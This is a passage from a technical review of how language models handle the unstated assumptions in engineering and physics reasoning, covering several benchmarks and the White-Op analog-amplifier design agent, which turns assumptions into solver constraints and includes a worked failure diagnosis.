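If RL is infinite, a matched amplifier must have gm equal to 1/RS. If RL is finite, gm can be larger, which makes the signal stronger relative to the transistors' noise. With RF at 1,000 ohms and γ at 1, solving the full circuit gives a noise factor of 2.44 for infinite RL and 1.72 for an RL of 1,000 ohms, which is below Gemini's supposed minimum of 2. The lower noise factor requires nearly twice the transconductance, which usually means more power. Gemini treated finite RL as an imperfection to remove, but a designer can use it to reduce the noise factor.

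The third failure was in a quadrature oscillator, which consists of two coupled oscillators running a quarter of a cycle apart. The coupling shifts their frequency away from the natural resonance. For small signals, Razavi gives the shift as

Δω = (gmc/gm1) / (2·Rp·C),

where gmc is the transconductance of the coupling transistors, gm1 that of the transistors that sustain the oscillation, Rp the resistance that represents energy loss, and C the capacitance at each node. Gemini's answer was gmc/(2·C). The two agree only if gm1·Rp equals 1. Below that value the oscillation dies out, so Gemini's formula describes a circuit at the very edge of oscillating. Designers leave a margin, and with gm1·Rp at 3, Gemini's shift is three times too large. Razavi inferred this assumption from the formula, since Gemini didn't mention it. He adds that in a typical design the transistors switch almost fully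 on and off, so a ratio of currents should replace the ratio of transconductances.

Other mistakes were about which effect dominates. Razavi asked whether widening two transistors in a comparator, a circuit that decides which of two voltages is higher, would make it faster. Gemini's answer was that it would be slower, because the transistors' capacitance grows faster than their transconductance. But other components add a fixed capacitance, C0, at the same nodes. If the transistors add c·W at width W and their transconductance grows as √W, speed is proportional to √W/(C0 + c·W), which rises until c·W equals C0 and then falls. Gemini's reasoning therefore holds only above that width, and a designer would start with narrower transistors.

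Gemini also mistook an unfamiliar circuit for a familiar one. Razavi showed it a frequency divider with an extra inverter that creates a faster path around one stage. Gemini described the inverter as a keeper, a common arrangement for holding a stored value. When Razavi pointed out that the connections were different, Gemini apologised and suggested that the drawing contained a mistake. This resembles the strong-prior errors that Liu and colleagues found in quantum field theory, except that Razavi's correction didn't help.

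The overall score is less informative than these individual mistakes. One person wrote the questions, supplied the reference answers and marked one model's replies. There were only 20 questions, and no engineers answered them for comparison, so nobody knows whether 55% is below what a working designer would score. The reference answers on the ring oscillator's resistance and the amplifier's noise draw on Razavi's own articles from 2024. A competent engineer who hadn't read those articles might have made the same mistakes, at least at first.

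### Filling in the steps behind a known result

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better in *Grading the Unspoken*, the study of tacit reasoning in quantum field theory and string theory. Yu and colleagues wrote twelve questions about claims that papers usually make without full justification. They marked each answer at five levels: whether it made a correct main statement, named the key concept, gave a connected argument, supplied the steps that papers omit, and added something further, such as the regime in which the claim holds.

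One question concerns the claim that symmetry breaking can happen only in infinite space. Symmetry breaking means that a system settles into one of several states of equal energy, as a magnet does when it points up rather than down. An answer earns credit for a connected argument if it explains that quantum tunnelling mixes these states in a finite space, so the true lowest-energy state is not any single one of them. To earn credit for the omitted steps, it must also show why the lowest-energy state must be a mixture and that tunnelling fades exponentially as the volume grows. This exponential fading is why physicists can apply the idea to real magnets, which are finite but very large.

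The table gives the number of questions, out of twelve, on which five of the models satisfied the top three levels.

| Model | Connected argument | Omitted steps | Something further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on the omitted steps was 0.92, and GPT-5.2's was 0.58. The other eight entries, which include one model tested both with and without extended reasoning, ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. Each question is worth 0.083, so GPT-5.2 answered only one more question correctly than Qwen3.5. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be explained by chance differences in marking. However, Yu and colleagues' conclusion that models fail systematically at this level doesn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed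 one question.

The same model scored 55% on Razavi's test. The two tests differ in subject and marking, and Razavi's questions came with diagrams, but the tests also differ in whether the model is given the result. Nearly all of Yu and colleagues' questions include a true result, which the model has to explain. It can look for steps that lead to that result, and a step that leads elsewhere is a sign of an error. Gemini had no such result to work towards when Razavi asked for the frequency of an oscillator, and an engineer deriving a formula for a new circuit has none either.

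The column for adding something further is also relevant, because a model can earn that credit by stating where a claim holds. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro earned it on only half the questions. The column is only a loose measure of how often models volunteer the limits of a result, because the questions didn't ask for anything further and a model could also earn the credit with an example or an alternative argument.

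### Stating assumptions and choosing formulas

Two engineering benchmarks mark assumptions separately from the rest of the solution, and at first sight they disagree.

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested models on 420 calculations from a graduate textbook. The calculations concerned heat shields and airflow for hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than about five times the speed of sound. Gemini 3 Pro marked each solution from zero to two on eight qualities, including choice of formula, arithmetic, and whether the solution stated and justified its key assumptions. Every model with detailed results scored lowest on assumptions. GPT-5.2 scored 1.63 on assumptions and 1.86 on choice of formula, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.91 and 1.61.

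One problem was to prove that the pressure pattern on a vehicle stops depending on its Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) when that number is very high. GPT-5.2 used a linearised theory, which assumes that the vehicle disturbs the air only slightly and works up to about Mach 3. It stretched the coordinates to remove the Mach number from the equation, then declared the result proved. The judge gave it 20 out of 100 because the theory breaks down at hypersonic speeds, an error that checking only the conclusion would have missed.

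Zheng and colleagues present this case as correct mathematics applied in the wrong regime, but the argument seems to fail even within the linearised theory. In that theory, the pressure coefficient on a surface tilted by a small angle θ is 2θ/√(M² − 1), which depends on the Mach number M. Stretching the coordinates removes M from the equation but makes the new coordinates depend on it, so M reappears when one converts the solution back to the original coordinates.

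For most of the models with detailed results, between 12% and 14% of solutions had a numerical answer within 10% of the reference but scored low on reasoning. The reasoning score also covers presentation and interpretation, so not all of these solutions used a wrong formula.

Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, found that assumptions were among the stronger parts of models' solutions. They tested two vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, on 696 problems in mechanics, heat transfer, fluids and thermodynamics. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked eight parts of each solution out of ten, and assumptions had the third-highest average for both models. Its instructions were to deduct seven points for an assumption that wrongly changed the solution's approach, and to give that part at most four if an assumption contradicted the problem. In one example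 from the instructions, hot water loses heat through a pipe to the surrounding air, and a student who neglects convection, the heat that moving air carries away, has removed an essential part of the problem.

| Part of the solution, marked separately | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 7.93 | 5.85 |
| Choice of equation | 8.14 | 4.40 |
| Algebra and arithmetic | 4.34 | 2.30 |
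| Final answer | 5.74 | 3.41 |

The instructions to the models probably explain much of the disagreement. Wasiq and colleagues required every solution to state two to four key assumptions, with a short justification for each. They gave examples, such as a steady state and heat flowing in one direction only. Many textbook problems need exactly those assumptions, so a model can score well by listing the usual ones. Zheng and colleagues' standard instructions required the solution steps but no list of assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had no calculator, which makes its algebra look worse than that of an agent with tools.

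These scores depend heavily on the marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 when the judge marked all eight parts together, but 2.9 under the full scheme, which marks each part separately and lowers the marks of later parts when earlier ones are wrong. In the marking instructions for assumptions, the sample verdict after the hot-water example is mistakenly about a different problem, with heated walls. Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the automatic marks and human ones, but the human marks were not independent. The nine student raters first judged each part right or wrong without seeing the automatic marks, then saw those marks and rated them on a scale from much too low to much too high. The researchers calculated the human marks by moving the automatic ones up or down by at most two points to match these ratings, so close agreement was almost inevitable.

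### Open-ended problems and whole designs

Textbook problems leave the solver little to decide, but *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling competitions, where the solver has to choose what to include, what to neglect and how to trade one goal against another. Human solutions averaged 8.74 points, and the best of 16 models scored close to 7. The models were reasonably good at picking out relevant information but weaker at handling uncertainty and at domain-specific reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues define to include recognising valid approximations and implicit assumptions.

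This is the only one of these studies in which people and models worked on the same problems. The people were prize-winning competition entrants and top students, so the gap is between the models and very good human work. The models were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a gap of less than two points in 2025 is poor evidence of a gap in late 2026.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrote their more structured problems to find out what limited the models. They changed the numbers and the setting, then added the relevant formulas and definitions, and finally reduced each problem to pure mathematics. On multi-step problems, the score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell 11.4 percentage points when the numbers and setting changed. It rose 16.6 points with the formulas and definitions, and another 15.5 when only the mathematics remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score changed by no more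 than 2.5 points at any stage. Turning a situation into equations was a large part of the difficulty for the small model, while the stronger model could mostly do it without help.

The most recent results come from tests of whole designs. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) contains 50 tasks from 17 chip designers, ranging from a five-transistor amplifier to complete data converters. Each agent had two hours, a circuit simulator and a full list of electrical specifications. A separate program then tested the finished circuit, which passed only if it met every specification. Claude Fable 5 passed on 78% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol on 68%, and the weakest of the 15 configurations on 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 18 all three times, so its success on a given task was partly luck.

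Of the 1,388 failed attempts, 98.3% produced a circuit that followed all the rules but failed the electrical tests, so faulty file formats were not the main problem. Some of these circuits narrowly missed one limit, and others did the wrong thing altogether. The percentage doesn't show how many failures began with a wrong assumption.

An agent in this benchmark can recover from mistakes like those Razavi found. If it wrongly expects a wider transistor to slow the circuit down, it can try one and measure the speed. A high pass rate therefore shows that an agent can reach a working design, which is what many engineers want, but not that it knew beforehand which formula would fail. The distinction matters less when simulation is quick and the specifications are complete, as in this benchmark, where a single simulation took at most about three minutes and the designers had already decided everything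 the circuit needed to do.

### Missing judgement or unused judgement

A model that omits a necessary assumption may lack the judgement to supply it, or may have that judgement but use it only when prompted. A better prompt would fix only the second problem.

Yu and colleagues tested this on the question that seemed to depend most on noticing something unstated. The question presents two common claims about anomalies in quantum theory that appear to contradict each other. The contradiction is only apparent because physicists use "anomaly" for two different things. One destroys a symmetry, while the other leaves it intact but limits what one can do with it. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to check whether the word had the same meaning in both claims, Qwen3.5's score rose from zero to four out of five. Yu and colleagues conclude that such hints activate an ability the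 model already has, since they contain no new technical content.

The rest of their results are less encouraging. Eight of the ten entries scored below four without a hint, and of these only Qwen3.5 reached four with it. Six others gained one point, though MiniMax M2.7 did so only with this wording of the hint. GPT-4.1 fell from three to one. With a second wording, Qwen3.5 scored only two. These scores all come from a single question, so some of the changes may be due to chance. It's also debatable whether the hint was free of content, because it supplied the suspicion that one word has two meanings, which is the main insight the question calls for.

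Zheng and colleagues tried a prompt that contains no hints about the answer. It lists seven steps for any calculation, including identifying the flow regime, justifying the formula for that regime and checking whether the result is plausible. The model must flag any step it can't complete. The table shows the prompt's effect on a scale from zero to two.

| Model | Assumptions, before and after | Choice of formula, before and after |
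|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92, 1.61 | 1.62, 1.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.03, 1.68 | 1.71, 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.61, 1.22 | 1.10, 1.14 |

The seven-step prompt made the models much better at writing down their assumptions but barely changed which formula they chose. A one-page sheet of 20 common formulas helped more with that choice. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the prompt, and raised GPT-5.2's score, which started higher, by 0.05. This suggests that wrong formulas came more from gaps in knowledge than from carelessness.

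The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. The seven steps closely follow the qualities the judge was marking, so some of the improvement is just the model supplying those qualities. Gemini 3 Flash's scores are also oddly low for a model that missed only one problem in QFT-Bench, and they may reflect a fault in the test setup, although the other two models show the same pattern.

*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* makes a similar comparison for whole designs. General circuit design guides, which GPT-5.6 Sol had distilled from earlier attempts, changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate after six hours by no more than 3.3 percentage points. A reference circuit suited to the task raised it by 18.7 points. The reference mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol reach a working design sooner, which suggests that the stronger model could usually find a suitable circuit for itself.

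Each explanation therefore seems right for a different part of the job. Models often know the standard assumptions but, like human experts, leave them out unless the prompt requires them. Asking for them in the prompt is an easy and effective fix. Choosing the right method for an unusual case depends more on specific knowledge, and general advice has done little to help with it. When Razavi's follow-up questions reminded Gemini that the ring was oscillating, it only gave a different wrong answer, which is consistent with this.

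The kind of prompt also determines whether a test measures the model's judgement or that of the person who wrote the prompt. An engineer can attach the seven-step list to any problem without knowing the answer, but a hint that a particular word has two meanings, or that a circuit is oscillating, has to come from someone who has already noticed the assumption most likely to be wrong.

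## Turning tacit judgements into written conditions

White-Op, from Fudan University, requires the agent to write down its assumptions as inequalities at three points in a derivation. A numerical solver must later satisfy these inequalities. Each one, which Chen and colleagues call a hypothetical constraint, is an explicit hypothesis that someone can test.

### Symbols for the model, numbers for the solver

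In many circuit-design agents, the model proposes component values, reads the simulation results and proposes better values. White-Op's model instead derives formulas for gain, bandwidth and stability and turns them into an optimisation problem, with a quantity to maximise and a list of conditions the answer must satisfy. It then writes a program that solves the problem numerically, rather than choosing the values itself.

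Chen and colleagues divide the work this way because they consider language models good at symbolic mathematics and programming but less reliable with precise numbers. The studies they cite for the numerical weakness date from 2023, and more recent agents have tuned amplifiers quite successfully, so this reason is now weaker.

Chen and colleagues' other reason, which has held up better, is that engineers can check written reasoning. An engineer can check little except the result if a model just raises a capacitor from 1.0 to 1.2 picofarads, but if it writes that GBW is G1/Cm and states when this holds, the engineer can check the claim before running anything and see which component to change. Chen and colleagues want the reasoning written down mainly for the next stage, when a designer replaces the ideal blocks with transistors and has to find out why something has stopped working.

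### From the circuit to the exact transfer function

The agent starts with a netlist (a text list of the components and their connections), the allowed range of each variable, and the specifications. It first describes the circuit in words, including every signal path and whether each stage inverts the signal. Chen and colleagues require this step because it reduces careless sign errors in the equations.

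In the two-stage amplifier, G1 inverts the signal on its way to the internal node, and G2 inverts it again on its way to the output. A third block, Gf, connects the input directly to the output without inverting the signal.

The agent then applies Kirchhoff's current law, which requires the currents leaving any node to add up to zero. With V1 as the voltage at the internal node, the two equations are

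G1·Vin + V1·(1/R1 + s·Cp) + s·Cm·(V1 − Vout) = 0

−Gf·Vin + G2·V1 + Vout·(1/Ro + s·CL) + s·Cm·(Vout − V1) = 0.

Here R1 and Cp are the stray resistance and capacitance at the internal node. Ro stands for three resistances in parallel at the output, one from each of the two blocks that drive it and one from the load. The first equation gives V1 in terms of Vin and Vout. Substituting this into the second leaves only Vin and Vout, and their ratio is the transfer function (a1·s + a0)/(b2·s² + b1·s + b0), with

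- a0 = G1·G2 + Gf/R1
- a1 = Gf·(Cm + Cp) − G1·Cm
- b0 = 1/(R1·Ro)
- b1 = G2·Cm + (CL + Cm)/R1 + (Cm + Cp)/Ro
- b2 = Cm·CL + Cp·CL + Cp·Cm.

Writing 1/Ro as the sum of its three parts gives b1 its nine products.

### Dropping terms

Two features of an ordinary amplifier simplify most of these expressions. Each stage has a gain well above one, which makes G2 much larger than 1/R1 or 1/Ro, and the stray capacitance Cp is much smaller than Cm or CL. Dropping the term CL/R1 also requires a limit on the load capacitance. White-Op's first three hypotheses, A1 to A3, are the inequalities that let the agent drop terms.

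To see how much each deletion changes the result, suppose G1, G2 and Gf are 12, 150 and 15 microamps per volt, R1 is 5 megohms, Ro is 250 kilohms, and Cm, CL and Cp are 2, 10 and 0.05 picofarads. The coefficients below are in the matching units.

| Coefficient | Exact value | Largest product alone | Error from dropping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1,803 | G1·G2 = 1,800 | −0.2% |
| b1 | 310.6 | G2·Cm = 300 | −3.4% |
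| b2 | 20.6 | Cm·CL = 20 | −2.9% |
| a1 | 6.75 | Gf·Cm = 30 | +344% |

Dropping terms works well for three of the coefficients but fails badly for a1, which is a difference between two large products that nearly cancel. Replacing Cm + Cp with Cm lowers a1 from 6.75 to 6, even though Cm is 40 times larger than the stray capacitance Cp. If Gf were 11.8 instead of 15, the same replacement would change a1 from +0.19 to −0.4, so a term that is small compared with every other term in an expression can still determine its sign.

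### Finding the poles and placing the zero

The next hypothesis, B1, requires the two poles to be far apart, which allows the agent to use the separated-poles shortcut instead of the quadratic formula. With the shortened coefficients, the upper pole is at G2/CL and the lower one at 1/(R1·Ro·G2·Cm), both in radians per second. In the example, these come to 2.39 MHz and 424 Hz, compared with exact values of 2.40 MHz and 410 Hz. The upper pole is more accurate than either b1 or b2 because both coefficients are about 3% too low and the errors mostly cancel in their ratio.

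The zero is at −a0/a1, so the sign of a1 determines whether the zero reduces or increases the output's lag. Without the direct path, Gf would be zero, a1 would equal −G1·Cm, and the zero would always add lag. Designers include the path to prevent this. The zero reduces the lag if Gf·(Cm + Cp) is greater than G1·Cm. The zero's position depends on hypothesis C1.

| Hypothesis | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
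| A1, A2, A3 | Simplifying the transfer function | Keep the dropped terms small |
| B1 | Solving for the poles | Keeps the poles far apart, so that each has a short formula |
| C1 | Placing the poles and zero | Keeps the zero where it doesn't threaten stability |

White-Op treats all five the same way, but they are two different kinds of statement. The A and B hypotheses are validity conditions, so if one of them is false, a formula is wrong. C1 is a design decision. If it is false, every formula may still be accurate, but the amplifier may be bad.

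### One optimisation problem

The agent now has formulas for gain, GBW, phase margin and power in terms of the components. It combines them into a single problem, which is to maximise GBW (in megahertz) times load capacitance (in picofarads), divided by power (in milliwatts). The answer has to satisfy

- the specifications, which in Chen and colleagues' experiments were a gain above 60 decibels (a factor of 1,000), GBW above 0.5 MHz, power below 250 microwatts and a phase margin between 45 and 90 degrees
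- the upper and lower limits on each variable
- all the A, B and C hypotheses.

This arrangement avoids a circularity. A designer needs the component values to know which terms are small, but the purpose of simplifying the formula is to choose those values. White-Op assumes that certain terms are small, derives the formula, and then restricts the solver to values that make the assumption true.

White-Op's circuit model also links the variables by calculating the stray capacitance Cp as G2 divided by a constant for the manufacturing process, so a stronger second stage has a larger stray capacitance. In the example, that constant would be 3 billion radians per second. If the designer's assumption that Cp is negligible were written as a condition that Cp stay below a tenth of Cm, it would then limit the strength of the second stage, G2, to 600 microamps per volt.

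Such limits matter more for an optimiser than for a person, because an optimiser searches for whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the formulas. In the example, cutting Cm from 2 to 0.8 picofarads raises the GBW formula's result from 0.95 to 2.39 MHz without changing the power. The phase margin calculated from the same short formulas is about 46 degrees, which meets the specification. But the full transfer function gives a GBW of only 1.81 MHz, so the formula's result is 32% too high. The five hypotheses are broadly meant to ensure small terms and separated poles, which doesn't rule out this error, since the upper pole is still more than 2,000 times higher than the lower one. Requiring the upper pole to be at least twice the GBW would limit the error from that pole to about 10%, and White-Op added this requirement after a simulation exposed the problem.

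Written conditions can also be too strict. Designers of three-stage amplifiers sometimes choose a complex pair of poles, and a hypothesis that all poles are real and far apart would prevent the solver from finding such a design.

The last step before solving is to turn the problem into a program. Chen and colleagues found that when a model wrote this code freely, it made different choices each time about scaling, solver settings and output format, which made the solving unstable, so they supply templates. Scaling is needed here because in standard units the example's b1 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and b2 about 2 × 10⁻²³, and numbers that small can prevent a solver from reaching an answer.

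### The rules people wrote for the agent

One of the rules in White-Op's instructions for choosing the hypotheses is to prefer inequalities to equalities. For example, a designer could remove the zero by making Gf·(Cm + Cp) equal to G1·Cm, but this would take away one of the solver's free choices, and no manufactured circuit would match it exactly. An inequality allows a range of values and can remain true when components vary a little.

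Another rule is to keep any term that decides the sign of a root. In a1, dropping G1·Cm makes the zero look helpful whatever the component values are, and dropping the Gf terms makes it look harmful. Either mistake would change the phase margin in the example by only about 4 to 6 degrees, because the zero is far above the GBW. The effect is larger when the second stage is weak. In an amplifier with no direct path and a second stage only twice as strong as the first, the zero adds roughly 27 degrees of phase lag at the frequency G1/Cm.

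The agent also has to decide how large "much larger" must be, since a solver can't use the sign ≫. Ten is a common choice, but it may not be enough when many terms are dropped. If each of the eight dropped products in b1 were a tenth of G2·Cm, together they would total 80% of it. In the example they total only 3.5%, so a factor of ten would do no harm there, but the inequalities alone don't guarantee that. A larger factor makes the formulas safer but leaves fewer designs for the solver to choose from.

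People therefore supply much of the expertise. Chen and colleagues decided at which three points a derivation needs hypotheses, what each kind of hypothesis is for, and how to choose them. They also anticipated the sign errors. The model still has to work out which terms are small in a given circuit and which inequality would keep them small, but this is a narrower task than deciding what could go wrong.

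The three rules are at least general, because none refers to a particular component or circuit. But they could have the same limitation as Zheng and colleagues' seven-step prompt, which barely improved the models' choice of formula.

The published experiments don't show how much the rules contribute, because they compare White-Op with three kinds of numerical search but not with the same model working without the rules. All nine circuits also come from a 2001 review of amplifier compensation by Leung and Mok, so the standard conditions for each may have been in the model's training data. A better test would give the model an unfamiliar circuit, once with the rules and once with only the specifications and a solver.

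### Programs that simplified circuit formulas

Engineers were automating parts of this process long before language models. Exact formulas for real circuits can be very long. The transfer function of the μA741, a classic amplifier with a couple of dozen transistors, has about 10³⁴ terms when multiplied out. Programs that derive such formulas have to discard nearly all the terms, and many do so by plugging in typical component values and removing the terms that turn out to be small.

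This check is sound at those values, but it doesn't show how far they can move before the formula fails. Shi (2017), in *Topological Approach to Symbolic Pole–Zero Extraction Incorporating Design Knowledge*, objects that the resulting formulas are also hard to interpret. Shi's program chooses terms by their form, looking for patterns of symbols associated with the gain of a stage or with compensation components, the quantities a designer thinks about when judging stability. For the two-stage amplifier, this would favour G2·Cm, the product of a stage's strength and the compensation capacitor.

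Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these programs made progress, but object that their rules are hidden in source code, inflexible and hard to interpret. They add that fixed rules have largely failed at the later step of placing the poles and zeros, because the right trade-off depends on the circuit. A language model can propose a new inequality for a new circuit without anyone writing more code. Unlike a fixed program, however, it may not make the same choice every time.

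### Recording an assumption and withdrawing it

The idea of attaching assumptions to each result in circuit analysis is about fifty years old. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes EL, a set of rules that works out voltages and currents step by step. Each time a rule produces a new fact, the system stores a justification that names the rule and the earlier facts it used. A user can read the justifications to see where a value came from.

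The system uses the same records when an assumption turns out to be wrong. Suppose a circuit has ten parts, each of which could be on or off, giving 1,024 combinations. The program assumes a state for each part and calculates until it finds two different values for the same voltage. As Doyle (1976) explains in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, Stallman and Sussman's method then reconsiders only the choices relevant to the failure, whereas a simple search would change whichever assumption it made last, even if that had nothing to do with the conflict. The program also records the combination that failed. If two of the ten assumptions caused the conflict, it never tries that pair again, which eliminates 256 of the combinations. When it withdraws an assumption, every fact that depended on it loses its support unless the program has another way to derive it.

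Circuit designers make temporary assumptions of this kind all the time. *Intelligent Book Circuit Language*, a draft from MIT, gives the example of a designer who assumes that a transistor's current gain is infinite and later retracts the assumption. Assuming infinite gain means ignoring the small current into the transistor's control terminal. Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, extended the idea from analysis to design. He described design as debugging plans that are almost right, and argued that this requires recording with every result the exact set of assumptions it depends on.

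White-Op comes close to meeting that requirement, but nothing enforces it. Stallman and Sussman's program stored the links between facts itself, so it always had a record of which assumptions a voltage depended on. In White-Op, the model writes those links as text. When a simulation disagrees with the theory, the model has to identify which hypothesis failed and then redo the design from that step onward. Redoing every later step is simple and safe, but it is closer to the older style of search, which ignored dependencies. It adds little work to a derivation with a handful of hypotheses, but would be more of a problem for one with hundreds.

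A different weakness of the older programs was that people had to write all the rules in advance. *AnaFlow* (Ahmadzadeh, Chen and Gielen, 2025) says that early expert systems for choosing component sizes failed because a designer's expertise was difficult to make fully explicit. A language model makes this easier by supplying some of the missing expertise when a circuit requires it.

### Agents that tune first and explain afterwards

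AnaFlow works differently from White-Op. Several agents describe the circuit, identify transistors that must match, and propose initial sizes. Other agents then simulate the design, explain what went wrong and change the sizes. If they get stuck, they can call a numerical optimiser. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AnaFlow met the specifications for a two-stage amplifier after nine full simulations, without using the optimiser. A reinforcement-learning program needed 1,035 simulations but finished in 14 minutes, compared with 24 for AnaFlow.

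The agents' explanations are often good engineering. In one case, the optimiser produced a fast amplifier with a gain of 318 when the target was 525. The agent pointed out that the optimiser had given every transistor the shortest length, which increases speed but lowers output resistance, and therefore gain. A designer could test this by lengthening the transistors. But the explanation came after the result, and it doesn't give the minimum length needed to reach the target gain. White-Op's hypotheses must be stated before the solver runs, so they can be used to rule out designs as well as explain them.

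Chen, Li and He (2025), in *White-Box Reasoning*, also had a model adjust values, but gave it better data. For each transistor, the model could consult tables of gm/Id, the ratio of transconductance to current, which the researchers had produced from detailed simulations. In each round, the model wrote down its observations, reasoning and planned changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash met the specifications for a two-stage amplifier in five rounds under typical conditions, and a sixth round covered variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. Without the tables, it took 15 rounds to succeed under typical conditions and failed on the variations. These are single design runs, but the large difference suggests that some of the trouble models have with numbers comes from lacking the right data.

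A model's written reasons may not accurately record what it did. According to the log, the model narrowed the two input transistors in the third round to reduce the bandwidth, but the paper's list of component values shows their width rising from 1 to 3 micrometres in that round. The list is probably wrong. Bandwidth had risen 2.5-fold in the previous round, more than the listed changes can easily explain, so the model had probably widened the transistors then. Whichever is wrong, a reader can't reconstruct the design from the explanation and the listed values together. White-Op reduces this risk because the solver can use only the inequalities in its program, though the program could still differ from what the model wrote in words.

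Both White-Op and the gm/Id method have been called "white-box", but they address different errors. White-Op's inequalities limit approximation error, while the gm/Id tables reduce model error because they describe simulated transistors instead of ideal blocks. Chen, Li and He argue that textbook formulas are no longer accurate for modern manufacturing processes. White-Op also uses a gm/Id-based tool, but only after the solver has finished, to convert the ideal blocks into transistors.

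## Testing the conditions by simulation and tracing a failure

White-Op's solver returns component values, along with the gain, GBW, phase margin and power that the agent's formulas predict for them. The agent then simulates the same circuit at the behavioural level. The simulator keeps every term in the circuit equations, so its results don't depend on the agent's hypotheses.

The agent checks the results against both the specifications and its own predictions. A design that meets every specification but does not match the predictions still counts as flawed, because the formulas that produced it must contain an error and it may have met the specifications by luck.

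If either check fails, the agent looks for a cause, traces it to the hypothesis that failed, adds or changes a condition, and redoes the derivation from that step. For example, if the solver finds no solution, one of the conditions may be too strict. If the simulated GBW is far below the predicted one, the gain must be falling faster than assumed in the formula. Chen and colleagues allowed up to three rounds per design.

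This loop can detect approximation error but not model error, because the formulas and the simulation both describe the same ideal blocks.

### The first design fails

Chen and colleagues describe one failure in detail, for the two-stage amplifier with a direct path from input to output.

| Quantity | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 69.26 dB | 69.27 dB |
| GBW | 377.6 MHz | 8.5 MHz |
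| Phase margin | 64.4° | 6.1° |
| Zero | 181.03 MHz | 181.23 MHz |
| Lower pole | about 120 kHz | 54.3 kHz |
| Upper pole | 191.8 kHz | 459.0 kHz |

The predicted design was very fast and comfortably stable. The simulated one had about a fortieth of the bandwidth and was close to oscillating.

The solver had reduced the compensation capacitor Cm to its lower limit of 10 femtofarads. A smaller capacitor always raises the predicted GBW, and with it the solver's score. But the capacitor also separates the poles, an effect Lundberg (2004) calls pole splitting in *Internal and External Op-Amp Compensation*, and a smaller capacitor separates them less. Both poles ended up close together, far below the predicted GBW.

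The agent's explanation was that the GBW formula holds only if the upper pole is above the GBW, and that nothing in the program required this. It proposed a new condition, C3:

|p2| ≥ 2·GBW,

where p2 is the upper pole. It then went back to the step where it had placed the poles and zero, and solved the problem again.

In their guidance for that step, Chen and colleagues tell the agent to make sure that the gain falls as if there were only one pole all the way to the GBW, which is equivalent to the missing condition. Gemini 3 Pro still omitted the condition, and Chen and colleagues present this as a reason to have the loop. The omission also shows that a general instruction to respect a principle is weaker than an inequality in the program, since the solver can't violate an inequality it has been given.

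### Checking the diagnosis by hand

The published numbers are detailed enough to test the agent's explanation with a calculator. Chen and colleagues don't report the following calculations.

The simulated gain of 69.27 dB is a factor of 2,907. Well above both poles, the gain is this factor multiplied by both pole frequencies and divided by the square of the frequency. Setting the result to one gives

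GBW = √(2,907 × 54.3 kHz × 459 kHz) = 8.5 MHz.

At that frequency, the lower pole adds 89.6 degrees of lag, the upper pole adds 86.9, and the zero removes 2.7. The total lag is 173.9 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 6.1 degrees. The two simulated poles and the zero therefore account for the whole failure, and the agent correctly identified the upper pole as the cause.

The predicted phase margin of 64.4 degrees comes entirely from the zero at 181 MHz. At 377.6 MHz, the two poles have each added their full 90 degrees of phase lag, which would leave no margin, and the zero then takes back 64.4 degrees. The program's phase formula thus included the upper pole, but its GBW formula ignored it, a contradiction that was present before anyone ran a simulation. If both formulas had included the upper pole, the gain at 377.6 MHz would have been about 0.001 instead of one.

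The agent also missed an error in its estimate of the upper pole. Its formula gave 191.8 kHz, but the true value was 459 kHz. The GBW assumption can't explain this error because the pole formula doesn't use GBW. In its diagnosis, the agent placed the pole somewhere between 190 and 460 kHz, treating a disagreement between theory and simulation as a range.

The poles' sum and product, which are proportional to b1/b2 and b0/b2, show where the error came from. By the agent's formulas, the lower pole should equal the GBW divided by the gain, or 130 kHz, so the printed "about 120" is a rough value.

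| | Agent's formulas | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the poles (b0/b2) | 24,900 kHz² | 24,900 kHz² |
| b1/b2 | 191.8 kHz | 513.3 kHz |

The products agree, so b0 and b2 were accurate, but b1 was too small by a factor of 2.7. The agent had kept only one of the nine products in b1, G2·Cm, and the eight it dropped added up to about 1.7 times G2·Cm. At least one of the eight must have been more than a fifth of G2·Cm, so G2·Cm was less than five times that product, short of the usual factor of ten for "much larger".

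The dropped products became important because most of them don't shrink with Cm. The load capacitance CL was 10 picofarads, a thousand times larger than Cm. For the product CL/R1 to stay below a tenth of G2·Cm, the second stage's transconductance times the first stage's resistance (G2·R1) would have had to exceed 10,000. The published values aren't enough to determine whether this product or another was the largest.

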